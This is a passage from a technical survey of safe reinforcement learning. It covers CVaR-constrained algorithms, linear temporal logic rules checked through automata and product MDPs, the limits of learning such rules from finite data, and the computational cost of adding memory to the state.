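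The constraint itself also leaves out the risk from randomising the first action, because it calculates the CVaR separately for each first action and averages the results. For *stick* at $\varepsilon=1/2$, the CVaR is 2 after a fast first delivery and 0 after a slow one. The average is 1, but the true CVaR is 2.

In two Safety Gym tasks with a limit of 25, they compared RAC with WCSAC, an earlier CVaR-constrained algorithm without memory, on 100 test runs per policy:

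| Constraint and algorithm | PointGoal: mean tail cost | PointGoal: reward | CarGoal: mean tail cost | CarGoal: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst half, WCSAC | 32.0 | 2.3 | 42.8 | 7.0 |
| Worst half, RAC | 16.3 | −3.1 | 12.3 | −22.5 |
| Worst tenth, WCSAC | 25.0 | 4.1 | 46.2 | 5.1 |
| Worst tenth, RAC | 20.0 | −3.7 | 13.0 | −28.8 |

RAC met every limit, but its rewards were much lower and it left much of the permitted cost unused. The brute-force results suggest that a policy with memory could do better. In a simulated data centre where every run had to stay within its budget, RAC exceeded it in 11.8% of cases, compared with at least 83% for Sauté.

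*Spectral-Risk Safe Reinforcement Learning with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) has a stronger theorem, which covers spectral risk measures. These average the cost over all runs, with weights that increase towards the worst ones. CVaR is the special case with equal weights in the tail and none elsewhere. The algorithm, SRCPO, follows the threshold method. An inner part learns a policy on the augmented state for given thresholds, and an outer part learns which thresholds are best. Because the outer problem may not be convex, SRCPO keeps a probability distribution over a finite set of candidates instead of following a gradient. With finitely many augmented states and actions, it converges to an optimal policy if a feasible one exists.

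The experiments set CVaR limits for simulated robots that had to reach targets, press buttons or walk. SRCPO had the highest reward among the methods that stayed within the cost thresholds in all tasks. However, the experimenters gave SRCPO's neural networks only the original state, to make the comparison fair to methods without memory. The theorem assumes the augmented state, so it doesn't cover the policies they tested.

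Trust-region methods limit how much the policy can change in one update, so that old data still predict the new policy's risk. Kim and Oh (2022), in *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk*, avoid thresholds by assuming that the total cost has a normal distribution. CVaR then depends only on the mean and the variance:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(C)=\mathbb{E}[C]+\frac{\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(\varepsilon))}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(C)},$$

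where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and distribution function of the standard normal distribution. They prove an upper bound on the CVaR after an update, but the bound relies on the same assumption. At $\varepsilon=1/2$ the formula gives 1.80 for *stick*, whose true CVaR is 2. The error is much larger for rare disasters. If a run costs 100 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing, the mean over the worst 1% of runs is 100, but the formula gives 27.5. The Chebyshev condition in VaR-CPO uses the same two numbers without assuming a normal distribution.

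Learning can be difficult even with the right memory. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to sparse feedback under Bäuerle and Ott's augmentation. The robot learns how far it exceeded the threshold only at the end of a run, and on most runs that amount may be zero. Earlier algorithms often needed workarounds, such as capping the rewards or gradually changing the risk level during training.

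Errors in the reward also matter more when the objective concerns the tail. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, consider an agent that maximises CVaR and learns the rewards from people's comparisons of its runs with a reference run. An adversary can reverse up to $N$ of these comparisons. If the agent knows the transition probabilities, its total loss over $K$ runs, relative to the best policy, grows at most in proportion to

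$$\sqrt{K/\varepsilon}+N/\varepsilon,$$

apart from logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the reward model. Reducing the tail fraction from 1 to 0.05 multiplies the bound's ordinary learning term by about 4.5, but its penalty for false comparisons by 20. The difference arises because CVaR can give a single bad run up to $1/\varepsilon$ times its normal weight, so an adversary does the most damage by distorting the rewards of the runs in the tail.

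## Rules about the order and recurrence of events

Some safety rules depend on the order of events, but swapping two steps of a run leaves its undiscounted total cost unchanged. For example, a hospital robot may visit the sterile store and then an isolation ward, but must not visit them in the reverse order. Both runs have the same total cost, so a limit on that total, its variance or its CVaR cannot distinguish them.

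### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which computer scientists first used to verify systems, can express such rules. A formula combines simple facts about the current state, such as "the robot is in room A", using "and", "or", "not" and a few temporal operators. $\mathsf G\,\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ holds now and at every later step, and $\mathsf F\,\varphi$ means that it holds now or at some later step. $\mathsf X\,\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ holds at the next step, and $\varphi\,\mathsf U\,\psi$ means that $\psi$ eventually holds and $\varphi$ holds until then.

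| Kind of rule | In words | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Never enter A | $\mathsf G\,\neg A$ |
| Ordering | Never enter B after A | $\mathsf G(A\to\mathsf G\,\neg B)$ |
| Response | Every request eventually gets an answer | $\mathsf G(\text{request}\to\mathsf F\,\text{answer})$ |
| Recurrence | Keep returning to A forever | $\mathsf{GF}\,A$ |
| Stability | Eventually reach A and stay there | $\mathsf{FG}\,A$ |

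Rules can be combined. *Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning from Linear Temporal Logic* (Bagatella, Krause and Martius, 2024) gives the example of a farming robot that has to keep returning to two fields without ever entering a third.

A formula is either true or false for each infinite trajectory, so a policy satisfies it with some probability. A safety requirement sets a minimum for that probability. We can treat a run that ends as staying in its final state forever.

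### Two rooms

Suppose the hospital robot starts at a hub. From there it can enter room A (the ward), enter room B (the store) or leave for good, and from either room it returns to the hub. One policy visits A and then B before leaving, and another visits the same rooms in the opposite order.

Under both policies, the robot enters and leaves each room once, so the undiscounted occupancy measures are identical. But the first policy breaks the rule "never B after A" with probability one and the second with probability zero, so no function of the undiscounted occupancy measure can express the rule.

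The discounted and per-time-step measures distinguish these two policies, but they aren't enough either. Consider two other policies, similar to the delivery policies *switch* and *stick*, in which the robot tosses a coin once and then makes two visits. Under the first, the coin decides the order in which it visits the two rooms. Under the second, the coin decides which room it visits twice. Both policies have the same occupancies at every time step, but the first breaks the rule in half of its runs and the second never does.

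The two original policies need memory because the robot has to make three different moves at the hub. Their memoryless counterpart chooses each move with probability 1/3 and breaks the rule in a quarter of runs. If the robot must also visit both rooms before leaving, no stationary policy succeeds in more than about 9% of runs, while a robot that remembers where it has been can always succeed.

### The automaton and the product MDP

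To track the rule, the designer can use an automaton with three states:

- *Clean*: the robot has not been in A. Entering A changes the state to *exposed*.
- *Exposed*: the robot has been in A. Entering B changes the state to *broken*.
- *Broken*: the robot has entered B after A. This state is permanent.

Adding the automaton's state to the robot's location gives the product MDP, a special case of state augmentation. The original occupancy measure has a single entry for moves from the hub into B, and the product MDP splits it into three:

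| State of the automaton when the robot enters B | A first | B first | Memoryless twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Exposed | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Broken | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Sum, as in the original measure | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The "exposed" entry is the probability of breaking the rule. Each run counts at most once, because the automaton stays in *broken* after the first violation. A limit on this entry is a linear constraint, and a limit of zero enforces the rule on every run. The flag for joint chance constraints is the simplest automaton of this kind, but this rule needs more than a flag for past violations, because the automaton must also record whether the robot has been in A.

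### Rules that no finite run settles

A finite run can show that the robot has broken an avoidance rule or reached a goal, but it cannot show whether the robot satisfies a recurrence rule such as "keep returning to A", because the visits may stop or resume later. So no single transition in the product MDP counts as a violation of a recurrence rule.

Long-run visit frequencies aren't enough to check every rule either. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) gives the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. A car that visits once and never returns has the same long-run frequencies as one that never visits, but only the first satisfies the rule.

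Automata for infinite runs therefore have acceptance conditions that depend on which states a run visits infinitely often. A deterministic Rabin automaton has one or more pairs of state sets. It accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits the first set infinitely often and the second only finitely often. One pair is enough for "eventually stay in A", with the first set representing being in A and the second representing being anywhere else.

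Many learning methods use limit-deterministic Büchi automata instead. These accept a run that visits an accepting state infinitely often, and some of their jumps between states are optional. For "eventually stay in A", the robot can declare at any time that it will stay in A from now on. The automaton then jumps to an accepting state and remains there as long as the robot stays in A. If the robot leaves A, the automaton moves permanently to a rejecting state. In the product MDP, the declaration is an extra action that doesn't move the robot.

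A declaration that turns out to be wrong can't make a run that breaks the rule count as satisfying it. *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees* (Shao and Kwiatkowska, 2023) proves that the highest achievable probability of satisfying the rule is the same in the product MDP as in the original. An optimal memoryless policy for the product gives an optimal policy with finite memory for the original.

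The remaining step is to replace "infinitely often" by an event that happens at a definite time. An end component is a set of product states, with a set of permitted actions for each, that meets two conditions:

1. No permitted action can take the robot out of the set.
2. The robot can get from any state in the set to any other by permitted actions.

With probability one, the states and actions that a run uses infinitely often form an end component. If that component meets the automaton's acceptance condition, the run satisfies the rule. Once the robot is in an accepting component, it can satisfy the rule with probability one by choosing among the permitted actions at random forever, since it then visits every state of the component infinitely often. Therefore

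$$\max_\pi\Pr(\text{the run satisfies the rule})=\max_\pi\Pr(\text{the run reaches an accepting end component}).$$

Suppose the farming robot can reach its fields only over a bridge that collapses with probability 0.1 on the first crossing and is safe afterwards. The robot can then satisfy the rule with probability at most 0.9, even though the rule concerns infinitely many visits. If the designer makes the accepting components absorbing, the probability of reaching one is linear in the undiscounted occupancy measure of the product MDP.

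### Several rules at once

A server with two clients may have to answer every request of each client, and favouring one client can make the other wait forever. The designer can set a minimum probability for each rule. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* reduces this problem to the linear program for several absorbing targets:

1. Build the product MDP with an automaton for every rule.
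2. For each set $R$ of rules, find target states from which some policy satisfies all rules in $R$ with probability one.
3. Add a final state for each $R$ and an action "commit to $R$" that leads there from these target states.
4. Remove the states from which no final state is reachable. This keeps the expected numbers of visits finite.
5. Solve a linear program whose variables $y(v,a)$ are the undiscounted occupancies of this enlarged MDP. Besides the flow equations, it has one constraint for each rule $i$ with minimum probability $r_i$:

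$$\sum_{R\ni i}\ \sum_v y(v,\text{commit to }R)\ \ge\ r_i.$$

The commit actions also provide the memory that such policies may need. Suppose a robot starts in hall 1 and can move to hall 2 at any time but never return. It should work in hall 1 infinitely often with probability 1/2, and likewise for hall 2. A memoryless policy that moves with any positive probability per step will eventually move, so the first rule fails with probability 1. A deterministic policy can satisfy only one of the rules. In the linear program, the robot commits to hall 1 with probability 1/2 and otherwise moves to hall 2 and commits there. It can carry this out by tossing a coin once and remembering the result.

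The same program gives the trade-off between rules. In one example from the paper, a robot has three actions. The first achieves goal 1 with probability 0.6 and never goal 2, the second achieves goal 2 with probability 0.8 and never goal 1, and the third achieves each with probability 0.5. If the robot must achieve goal 1 with probability at least 0.3, it can achieve goal 2 with probability at most 0.62, by choosing the third action 60% of the time and the second 40%.

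For a fixed set of rules, the method takes time polynomial in the size of the MDP, though the automata can be large. If every requirement is that a rule must hold with probability one or with positive probability, the linear program is unnecessary because the answer depends only on which transitions are possible, as it did for forbidden states.

### Turning a rule into a reward

If the transition probabilities are unknown, the designer can't write down the linear program. A learning algorithm can still update the automaton's state at every step, because the automaton is built from the rule alone. Most methods run ordinary reinforcement learning on the product MDP and give a reward for reaching accepting states. Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2020), in *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints*, point out that the return itself then represents the rule, whereas a constrained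 MDP keeps the constraint separate from the objective.

This works only if the policy with the highest return is also the one most likely to satisfy the rule. With discounting, that can fail even for "eventually reach the goal". Suppose a quick action reaches the goal at once with probability 0.9 and otherwise destroys the robot. A patient action reaches it with probability 0.001 per attempt and can be repeated forever without danger, so it succeeds with probability one. With a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and $\gamma=0.99$, the quick action is worth 0.9 and the patient one only

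$$\frac{0.001}{1-0.999\cdot0.99}\approx0.09.$$

The patient action has the higher discounted return only if $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.99989. If its chance of success per attempt were smaller, $\gamma$ would have to be even closer to 1, so no discount factor is high enough for every environment.

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) prove in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that a better choice of discounted reward can't solve this problem. They fix the states, actions and labels (the facts that a formula refers to). For any discounted reward, even one that depends on the whole history, there are transition probabilities under which some policy is optimal for the reward but not for reaching the goal. The same holds for avoiding unsafe states.

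Average rewards do better, since a reward of 1 for every step after the robot has reached the goal has a long-run average equal to the probability of reaching it. But Alur and colleagues show that, even with average rewards, no reward machine that depends only on labels works in every environment for the rule "keep returning to b". For example, a reward of 1 for every step in b can give the worse of two routes a higher average. Suppose the first route leads to b permanently with probability 0.9 and otherwise to a dead end, while the second is certain to visit b on every tenth step. Only the second route is certain to satisfy the rule, but its average reward is 0.1, compared with 0.9 for the first.

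Other methods change the MDP as well as the reward. Alur and colleagues describe a 2019 method by Hahn and co-workers that ends the run as a success with probability $1-\lambda$ after each visit to an accepting state. A run that keeps visiting accepting states forever ends this way with probability one. However, a run that visits $n$ of them and then gets trapped where it can't reach any more also counts as a success with probability $1-\lambda^n$, which is 63% at $\lambda=0.99$ and $n=100$. The method finds the best policy if $\lambda$ is close enough to 1, but how close depends on how long a run can keep visiting accepting states before it gets trapped, which in turn depends on the unknown transition probabilities. A method by Bozkurt and co-workers with two discount factors has the same weakness.

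Bagatella and colleagues build on a related scheme that discounts only at accepting states, so slow progress does not reduce the reward. The scheme can also lead to the wrong policy, because a run that is bound to fail still earns a reward proportional to $1-\gamma^n$. The robot gets no reward until it first reaches an accepting state, so Bagatella and colleagues add bonuses for progress through the automaton. Their algorithm starts with the assumption that the robot can move between neighbouring automaton states in a single step and corrects this assumption as data come in.

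### What finite data cannot guarantee

Even a perfect translation would leave a second problem. A standard guarantee for learning algorithms, called "probably approximately correct" (PAC), is that the policy will be within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum with probability at least $1-\delta$ after a number of samples that the user can calculate in advance. That number may depend on $\varepsilon$, $\delta$ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities.

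*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that an LTL formula allows such a guarantee in all finite MDPs if and only if it is finitary, meaning that there is a fixed number of steps after which we always know whether it is true. For example, "never enter B during the first 1,000 steps" is finitary, but "never enter B", "eventually reach A" and "keep returning to A" are not.

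Their proof uses two MDPs that look the same until a rare event occurs. In a starting state, one action leads to the goal with probability $p$ and the other leads to a trap with probability $p$. Otherwise nothing happens. The second MDP swaps the two actions. A learner that has seen no departure from the starting state can only guess, and after $N$ samples the probability of this is at least $(1-p)^N$. In at least one of the two MDPs, the guess is wrong at least half the time, so the guarantee requires $\tfrac12(1-p)^N\le\delta$, or

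$$N\ge\frac{\ln(2\delta)}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

For $\delta=0.1$, the learner needs at least 1,609 samples if $p=0.001$ and 1.6 million if $p$ is one in a million. Since $p$ can be arbitrarily small, no fixed number is enough. The proof extends this to every formula that isn't finitary by choosing suitable labels for the states. The result holds even if the learner can sample any action in any state and may use a policy with memory. In experiments, Yang, Littman and Carbin found that existing algorithms needed more samples as $p$ became smaller.

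Alur and colleagues independently proved a narrower result for avoidance rules, and their proof also adapts to reaching a goal. Their criterion is different. It limits how many bad policies the algorithm may output over its lifetime, and the limit may be any function of the allowed quantities, not just a polynomial. The difficulty arises because a tiny change in the dynamics can reverse the best choice. Suppose a robot must choose one of two depots forever. One is safe, and in the other each step has a one-in-a-million chance of an accident. The probability of staying safe forever is therefore 1 in the first depot and 0 in the second, but a learner that takes 1,000 samples will almost certainly see no accident in either.

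The ordinary occupancy measure can express "never enter an unsafe state" as a zero-occupancy constraint. A rule can therefore be easy to express and still impossible to learn with a guarantee. In practice, this impossibility matters less if the robot works for a limited time. Over 1,000 steps, the dangerous depot has only about a 0.1% chance of causing an accident, and a rule with this time limit is finitary.

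### Learning without a deadline, or with more knowledge

Alur and colleagues left open whether every LTL rule has a translation into average rewards that preserves the optimal policies, and whether any algorithm can learn the best policy given unlimited time. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* answers yes to both. Its reward machine depends on states and actions as well as labels, so the positive answer doesn't contradict the earlier negative result.

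When the designer knows which transitions are possible, the translation selects small accepting end components in which each state has exactly one permitted action. The robot earns 1 per step while it follows these actions, and if it deviates it earns nothing from then on. Only runs that satisfy the rule can therefore have an average reward of 1. Rewarding every step in an accepting end component would not ensure this, because the robot could circle forever in a part of the component that has no accepting state.

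If the possible transitions are unknown, the reward machine also records every transition the robot has observed and recalculates the components when a new one occurs. A deviation then no longer rules out rewards forever, since a new transition gives the robot another chance to earn them. The number of possible records grows exponentially, but the translation is correct for all transition probabilities. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best average reward is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best probability of satisfying the rule.

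To maximise the average reward, the paper's algorithm solves a series of discounted problems. Round $k$ uses a discount factor of $1-1/k$, an error tolerance of $1/k$ and a failure probability of at most $1/k^2$. The failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability one only finitely many rounds fail, and from some round on every policy the algorithm returns is optimal. This result is compatible with the impossibility theorems because no one can tell from the data when that round has come.

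A deadline becomes possible if the designer knows more about the environment. Yang, Littman and Carbin cite a 2014 algorithm by Brázdil and co-workers that has a PAC guarantee if the user supplies the smallest positive transition probability, $p_{\min}$. If $p_{\min}=0.01$, a possible transition has at most about a 0.00004 chance of not appearing in 1,000 samples of its action, so the learner can assume that a transition missing from those samples is impossible. Another 2014 algorithm, by Fu and Topcu, requires knowing how long the MDP takes to settle into a steady state.

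Shao and Kwiatkowska use the same kind of knowledge to choose rewards and discount factors. Their choice depends on the expected number of visits to accepting states made by a run that eventually gets trapped, counted up to that point. They state that this number is at most $|S|/p_{\min}$, where $|S|$ is the number of states, but the bound is too low for some MDPs. Suppose a run is trapped only after ten heads in a row from a fair coin, and each tail resets the count. With ten counting states and a trap, the bound is 22. If all the counting states are accepting, the true number is 2,046. A valid general bound is $|S|/p_{\min}^{|S|}$, but using it can require rewards too small and discount factors too close to 1 for practical learning.

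Their proof that suitable parameters exist doesn't depend on this bound, and moderate values worked well in their experiments. Because the automaton is known, their algorithm can also calculate, after each real step, what would have happened from every other automaton state, and it learns from all of these cases. On a slippery eight-by-eight grid, the robot had to keep returning to one of two camps without falling into a hole. The new method found the optimal policy after about 150,000 steps, while three earlier methods were barely starting to converge after 1.2 million.

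All of these guarantees apply only to the final policy, so the robot may break the rule many times while it learns. Hasanbeig and colleagues address safety during training separately, by giving the robot limited prior knowledge of its own dynamics and letting it observe nearby dangers. The robot explores only where it predicts it will stay safe, and this region grows as its estimates become more certain.

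## What the added memory costs

A linear program for an augmented MDP has to cover every combination of an original state and a memory value. Take a warehouse robot with 1,000 possible locations. A flag that records whether the run has been safe so far doubles the number of states. An energy budget of 100 whole units has 101 possible remaining values, from 0 to 100, so it multiplies the number of states by 101. The factors for different variables also multiply:

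| Memory | Factor | States |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1,000 |
| Safety flag | 2 | 2,000 |
| Energy budget of 100 | 101 | 101,000 |
| Energy budget and a risk budget of 100 | 10,201 | 10,201,000 |
| Both budgets and the flag | 20,402 | 20,402,000 |
| Both budgets, the flag and the automaton for "never B after A" | 61,206 | 61,206,000 |

If the designer limits the probability of overspending instead of forbidding it, each budget needs an extra value for "over budget", so its factor is 102.

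With four actions and 200 time steps, the original program has 800,000 variables, and the program for the last row has about 49 billion. The larger program can leave out combinations that never occur, such as 90 units of energy used after three steps, but many may remain. By contrast, another limit on expected cost adds one inequality and no states.

### Long formulas

The automaton for "never B after A" has only three states, but automata can grow extremely fast with the length of an LTL formula. Suppose pallets with $n$-bit codes pass the robot one after another, and the run ends with an order for one code, which must match a pallet that has already passed. An LTL formula for this rule has a length roughly proportional to $n^2$. When the order arrives, the state of a deterministic automaton must record which of the $2^n$ codes have passed, so the automaton needs a different state for each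 of the $2^{2^n}$ possible sets of codes. There are 256 such sets for three-bit codes and about 4.3 billion for five-bit codes.

Translating the formula into a nondeterministic automaton, which may guess what will happen later, can add one exponential, and removing the guesses can add the other. An automaton used with an MDP must be at least partly deterministic because a policy can't base its guesses on random events that haven't happened yet. *From LTL and Limit-Deterministic Büchi Automata to Deterministic Parity Automata* (2017) credits Courcoubetis and Yannakakis with introducing limit-deterministic automata for this purpose, and gives a translation into fully deterministic automata whose size is at most doubly exponential in the formula's length.

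For a long time, most tools used deterministic Rabin automata. *Lazy Probabilistic Model Checking without Determinisation* (2013) warns that such tools, including the model checker PRISM, might fail on long formulas. According to *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024), newer translations avoid the computationally intensive step, and PRISM has built-in automata for the few most common rules. A designer with a short safety rule may therefore never encounter the worst case.

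*Lazy Probabilistic Model Checking without Determinisation* states that checking LTL formulas on MDPs is 2EXPTIME-complete, so doubly exponential time is enough and some inputs require it. For Markov chains, where there are no actions to choose, the problem is PSPACE-complete, so polynomial memory is enough. Restricting the language helps with chains but not with MDPs. *Two Variable vs. Linear Temporal Logic in Model Checking and Games* (2013) proves that the problem remains 2EXPTIME-hard for MDPs even if the only temporal operators are forms of "eventually". These results describe how complexity grows with the formula, not with the size of the MDP.

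### Large budgets

For budgets, the difficulty comes from the size of the numbers. Haase and Kiefer (2014), in *The Odds of Staying on Budget*, study whether some policy keeps the total cost within a budget with at least a given probability, when all costs are nonnegative whole numbers. They measure the size of a problem by the number of digits needed to write it down. A budget of one billion has ten digits but about a billion possible remaining values, so adding the running total to the state gives an exponential-time algorithm. Their results show how far one can improve on it:

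| | No state can repeat | States can repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Markov chain | PP-complete | In PSPACE, PosSLP-hard |
| MDP | PSPACE-complete | EXP-complete |

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. PP contains the problems for which a fast randomised program outputs "yes" with probability at least one half exactly when the correct answer is "yes". For a chain without repeating states, such a program simulates one run and checks whether its total is within the budget. This puts the problem in PP when the required probability is one half, and a small change to the chain reduces other required probabilities to that case.

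PP-complete problems are at least as hard as those in NP, but the hard part here is deciding whether a probability extremely close to the threshold is above or below it. About 18,000 simulated runs estimate the probability to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, which is usually accurate enough in practice.

If states can repeat, runs can be exponentially long, and their probabilities can have exponentially many digits. Haase and Kiefer show that the problem is then at least as hard as PosSLP, the task of deciding whether a sequence of additions, subtractions and multiplications gives a positive number. The intermediate results of these operations can be far too long to write down.

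In an MDP, one has to find a good policy before simulating it, and the best action can depend on the cost so far, so simulation isn't enough. In an example from the paper, the budget is 5 and the first step costs 1 or 3 with equal probability. The robot then chooses between a sure cost of 3 and a gamble that costs 1 or 6 with equal probability. It should take the sure cost after a first cost of 1 and gamble after a first cost of 3. This policy stays within the budget with probability 3/4, whereas every policy that ignores the first cost does so with probability 1/2.

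Haase and Kiefer connect this need for memory to the problem's complexity. If a policy without memory were always optimal, an algorithm could guess it and then solve the easier problem for Markov chains. That would make PSPACE-complete problems easier than most researchers believe.

The EXP-completeness result covers requirements that combine several inequalities, such as a total of exactly 50. For a single budget in an MDP with repeating states, Haase and Kiefer leave open whether the problem is in PSPACE.

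### Several budgets

*Percentile Queries in Multi-Dimensional Markov Decision Processes* (Randour, Raskin and Sankur, 2014) allows a separate probability limit for each of several total costs. For example, a delivery might have to arrive within an hour in 95% of runs and stay below a fuel limit in half of them. With $d$ kinds of nonnegative cost and a largest limit of $v$, the augmented MDP has at most about $|S|(v+2)^d$ states, where $|S|$ is the original number. Five costs with limits of 100 can therefore multiply the number of states by up to about 11 billion.

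Several limits on the *same* cost are much easier to handle. For example, a robot that must arrive within 60 minutes in half of all runs and within 90 minutes in 95% of them needs to track only one running total, the elapsed time. If all the limits apply when the robot reaches the same destination, solution time is polynomial in the number of limits.

Costs that can be negative, such as the energy a robot gains by recharging, make the problem much harder. With nonnegative costs, the memory can stop counting once the robot is over budget, because the total never falls again. If costs can have either sign, the total can rise without limit and still come back down. Randour and colleagues prove that no algorithm can solve the general problem with four kinds of cost, because such an MDP can simulate any computer program. Their proof needs runs of unlimited length, so it doesn't apply to shifts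 with a fixed number of steps.

### Zero variance and the subset-sum problem

Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that finding a policy with zero variance is NP-hard by encoding a simple puzzle in an MDP. The puzzle is to divide a list of positive whole numbers into two groups with the same sum. For the numbers 4, 5, 6 and 7, the MDP works as follows:

1. With probability 1/2, the run ends immediately with a total reward of 0.
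2. Otherwise it passes through four states in a fixed order. In the first state the robot chooses a reward of 4 or −4, in the second 5 or −5, and so on.
3. Half of all runs have a total of 0, so the variance is zero only if every other run has a total of 0 too.
4. The robot can achieve this exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Here $4+7=5+6$, so it can choose 4, −5, −6 and 7.

A fast algorithm for zero variance would therefore solve every puzzle of this kind. This is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-hard. With 60 numbers, there are about $10^{18}$ ways to choose the signs. But if no number exceeds 1,000, the running total has at most 120,001 possible values, so an algorithm can record which totals are possible at each of the 60 steps. If the numbers have 30 digits, the list of possible totals can be far too long to record.

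An algorithm is pseudopolynomial if its running time is polynomial in the *values* of the numbers rather than in their number of digits. Many problems with a running total have such algorithms. With integer rewards of absolute value at most $K$ and runs of $T$ steps, Mannor and Tsitsiklis need at most $|S|(2KT+1)$ augmented states. To test for zero variance, they check for each possible total whether the robot can guarantee that total on every run. For other variance limits, they give only an approximation algorithm.

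Leaving out the memory would not make the problem easier. For policies that see only the state and the time step, Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that the problem is strongly NP-hard, meaning it stays hard even when the numbers are small. Their proof encodes a list of logical conditions on true-or-false variables.

The first random step selects a condition. The robot chooses a variable that could satisfy it and receives 1 if the condition needs this variable to be true, or −1 if it needs it to be false. The next state records only the variable, and there the robot must choose the opposite reward. Without memory, it has to make the same choice for a given variable whatever the condition was, so it needs one set of truth values that satisfies every condition. A robot that remembers its running total can choose the opposite sign each time. The memory makes the MDP larger but removes the difficult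 search for those truth values.

### CVaR without a running total

CVaR takes little computation when a run's reward depends only on where the run ends. The robot doesn't need a running total, and the search over CVaR thresholds takes only one linear program per possible final reward. *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (Křetínský and Meggendorfer, 2018) shows that handling limits on expectation, value-at-risk and CVaR together takes polynomial time, both in this case and for long-run average rewards.

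With several kinds of reward, the problem becomes NP-hard. As in the delivery example, tossing a coin to choose between two policies can violate a CVaR limit that each satisfies, so such limits can force the robot to choose deterministically. The proof uses each such choice to represent the truth value of a variable in a logical puzzle. If the number of kinds of reward is fixed and the rewards depend only on the final state, the problem can again be solved in polynomial time.

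Křetínský and Meggendorfer also show that randomness can replace a large memory. Suppose each attempt to move to another hall succeeds with probability one in a million, and the robot should end up there in a quarter of runs. If it gives up after a fixed number of attempts, it has to count to about 288,000. If it instead gives up with probability three in a million after each failed attempt, it only has to remember whether it has given up.

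### Rounding costs

Since pseudopolynomial algorithms are fast when the numbers are small, designers can speed them up by using coarser units. An energy budget of one kilowatt-hour is 3.6 million joules, but only 100 units of 36,000 joules each. But coarser units introduce a rounding error at every step. If the robot rounds each step's energy use down to a multiple of $\delta$, then after $T$ steps it can have used almost $\delta T$ more energy than it has recorded. Rounding up prevents this but can leave most of the budget unused. For instance, 100 steps that each use 0.1 units count as 100 units, although they use only 10.

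Variance needs finer rounding than the mean. In the analysis by Mannor and Tsitsiklis, rounding changes the mean total by at most $\delta T$ and the mean squared total by at most $2KT^2\delta$. For runs of 100 steps with costs between 0 and 1 ($T=100$, $K=1$), $\delta=0.01$ guarantees an error of at most 1 in the mean and gives 10,001 possible totals. The same guarantee for the mean square requires $\delta=0.00005$ and about two million possible totals. These are worst-case bounds, and typical errors may be much smaller.

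No such bound exists for the probability of overspending. If every run costs 100.4 units, rounding down can change the probability of exceeding a budget of 100 from 1 to 0. A useful guarantee therefore has to allow for an error in the budget rather than in the probability.

Randour and colleagues do this for discounted costs, which are rarely whole numbers. Their algorithm returns "yes", "no" or "unknown", and a "yes" or "no" is always correct. "Unknown" means that some policy meets all the limits if they are slightly looser and none does if they are slightly stricter. The designer can make the gap between the looser and stricter limits as small as desired, but not zero. An exact algorithm would also have to decide whether some infinite sequence of zeros and ones has a given discounted sum, which no known algorithm could do when the paper appeared.

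The error has two parts. Ignoring everything after step $n$, as in Bäuerle and Ott's method, adds at most $\gamma^n c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, where $c_{\max}$ is again the highest cost of a step. Rounding to the nearest multiple of $\delta$ at each step adds at most $n\delta/2$. Suppose $c_{\max}=1$ and each part may be at most 0.05. Meeting both limits takes 51 steps and about 5,100 memory values at $\gamma=0.9$, and 757 steps and about 757,000 values at $\gamma=0.99$.

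### Grids for continuous states

If a robot's position is continuous, dynamic programming usually divides the space into cells and treats all positions in a cell alike. The robot's true probability of staying safe can then be lower than the calculated one. In their 2026 paper, Schmid and colleagues prove that a policy with a calculated safety of $\alpha$ has a true safety of at least

$$\alpha-N\,h\,V\,\Delta,$$

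where $N$ is the number of steps, $\Delta$ is the largest distance between two points in a cell, and $V$ is approximately the volume of the safe region for a regular grid. The constant $h$ limits how quickly the probability density of the next position changes with the current position.

The error bound shrinks in proportion to the cell size, but it can still be very large. Schmid and colleagues' simulated delivery robot takes 15 steps in a ten-by-ten area with cells of 0.2 by 0.2. For the noise in that simulation, $h$ is about 24, so the bound is several thousand, too large to be useful for a probability. Reducing it to 0.05 would take more than ten billion times as many cells. The 1,000 simulated runs of each policy are much better evidence of its safety.

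The number of cells also grows exponentially with the number of continuous variables. Halving each cell's width multiplies the number of cells by 4 for a position on a floor, which has two variables, and by 64 for a system with six.

### Learning with memory

A learning algorithm doesn't have to store the whole table. A neural network can take a running total as one more input. The memory adds no unknown probabilities, because the designer knows its update rule, so an algorithm that estimates transition probabilities can combine data from all memory values. An algorithm that learns a separate value for every state can reuse each real step to update the values for every other remaining budget, as Shao and Kwiatkowska's algorithm does for automaton states.

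Without such reuse, the robot may rarely encounter the situations where memory matters most. Suppose it makes 100 deliveries per run, chooses each speed at random while exploring, and has a budget of 70 fast deliveries. It uses up this budget in only about one run in 25,000, so it gets very little experience of making deliveries after the budget is gone. Starting some training runs with a smaller budget provides that experience much sooner.

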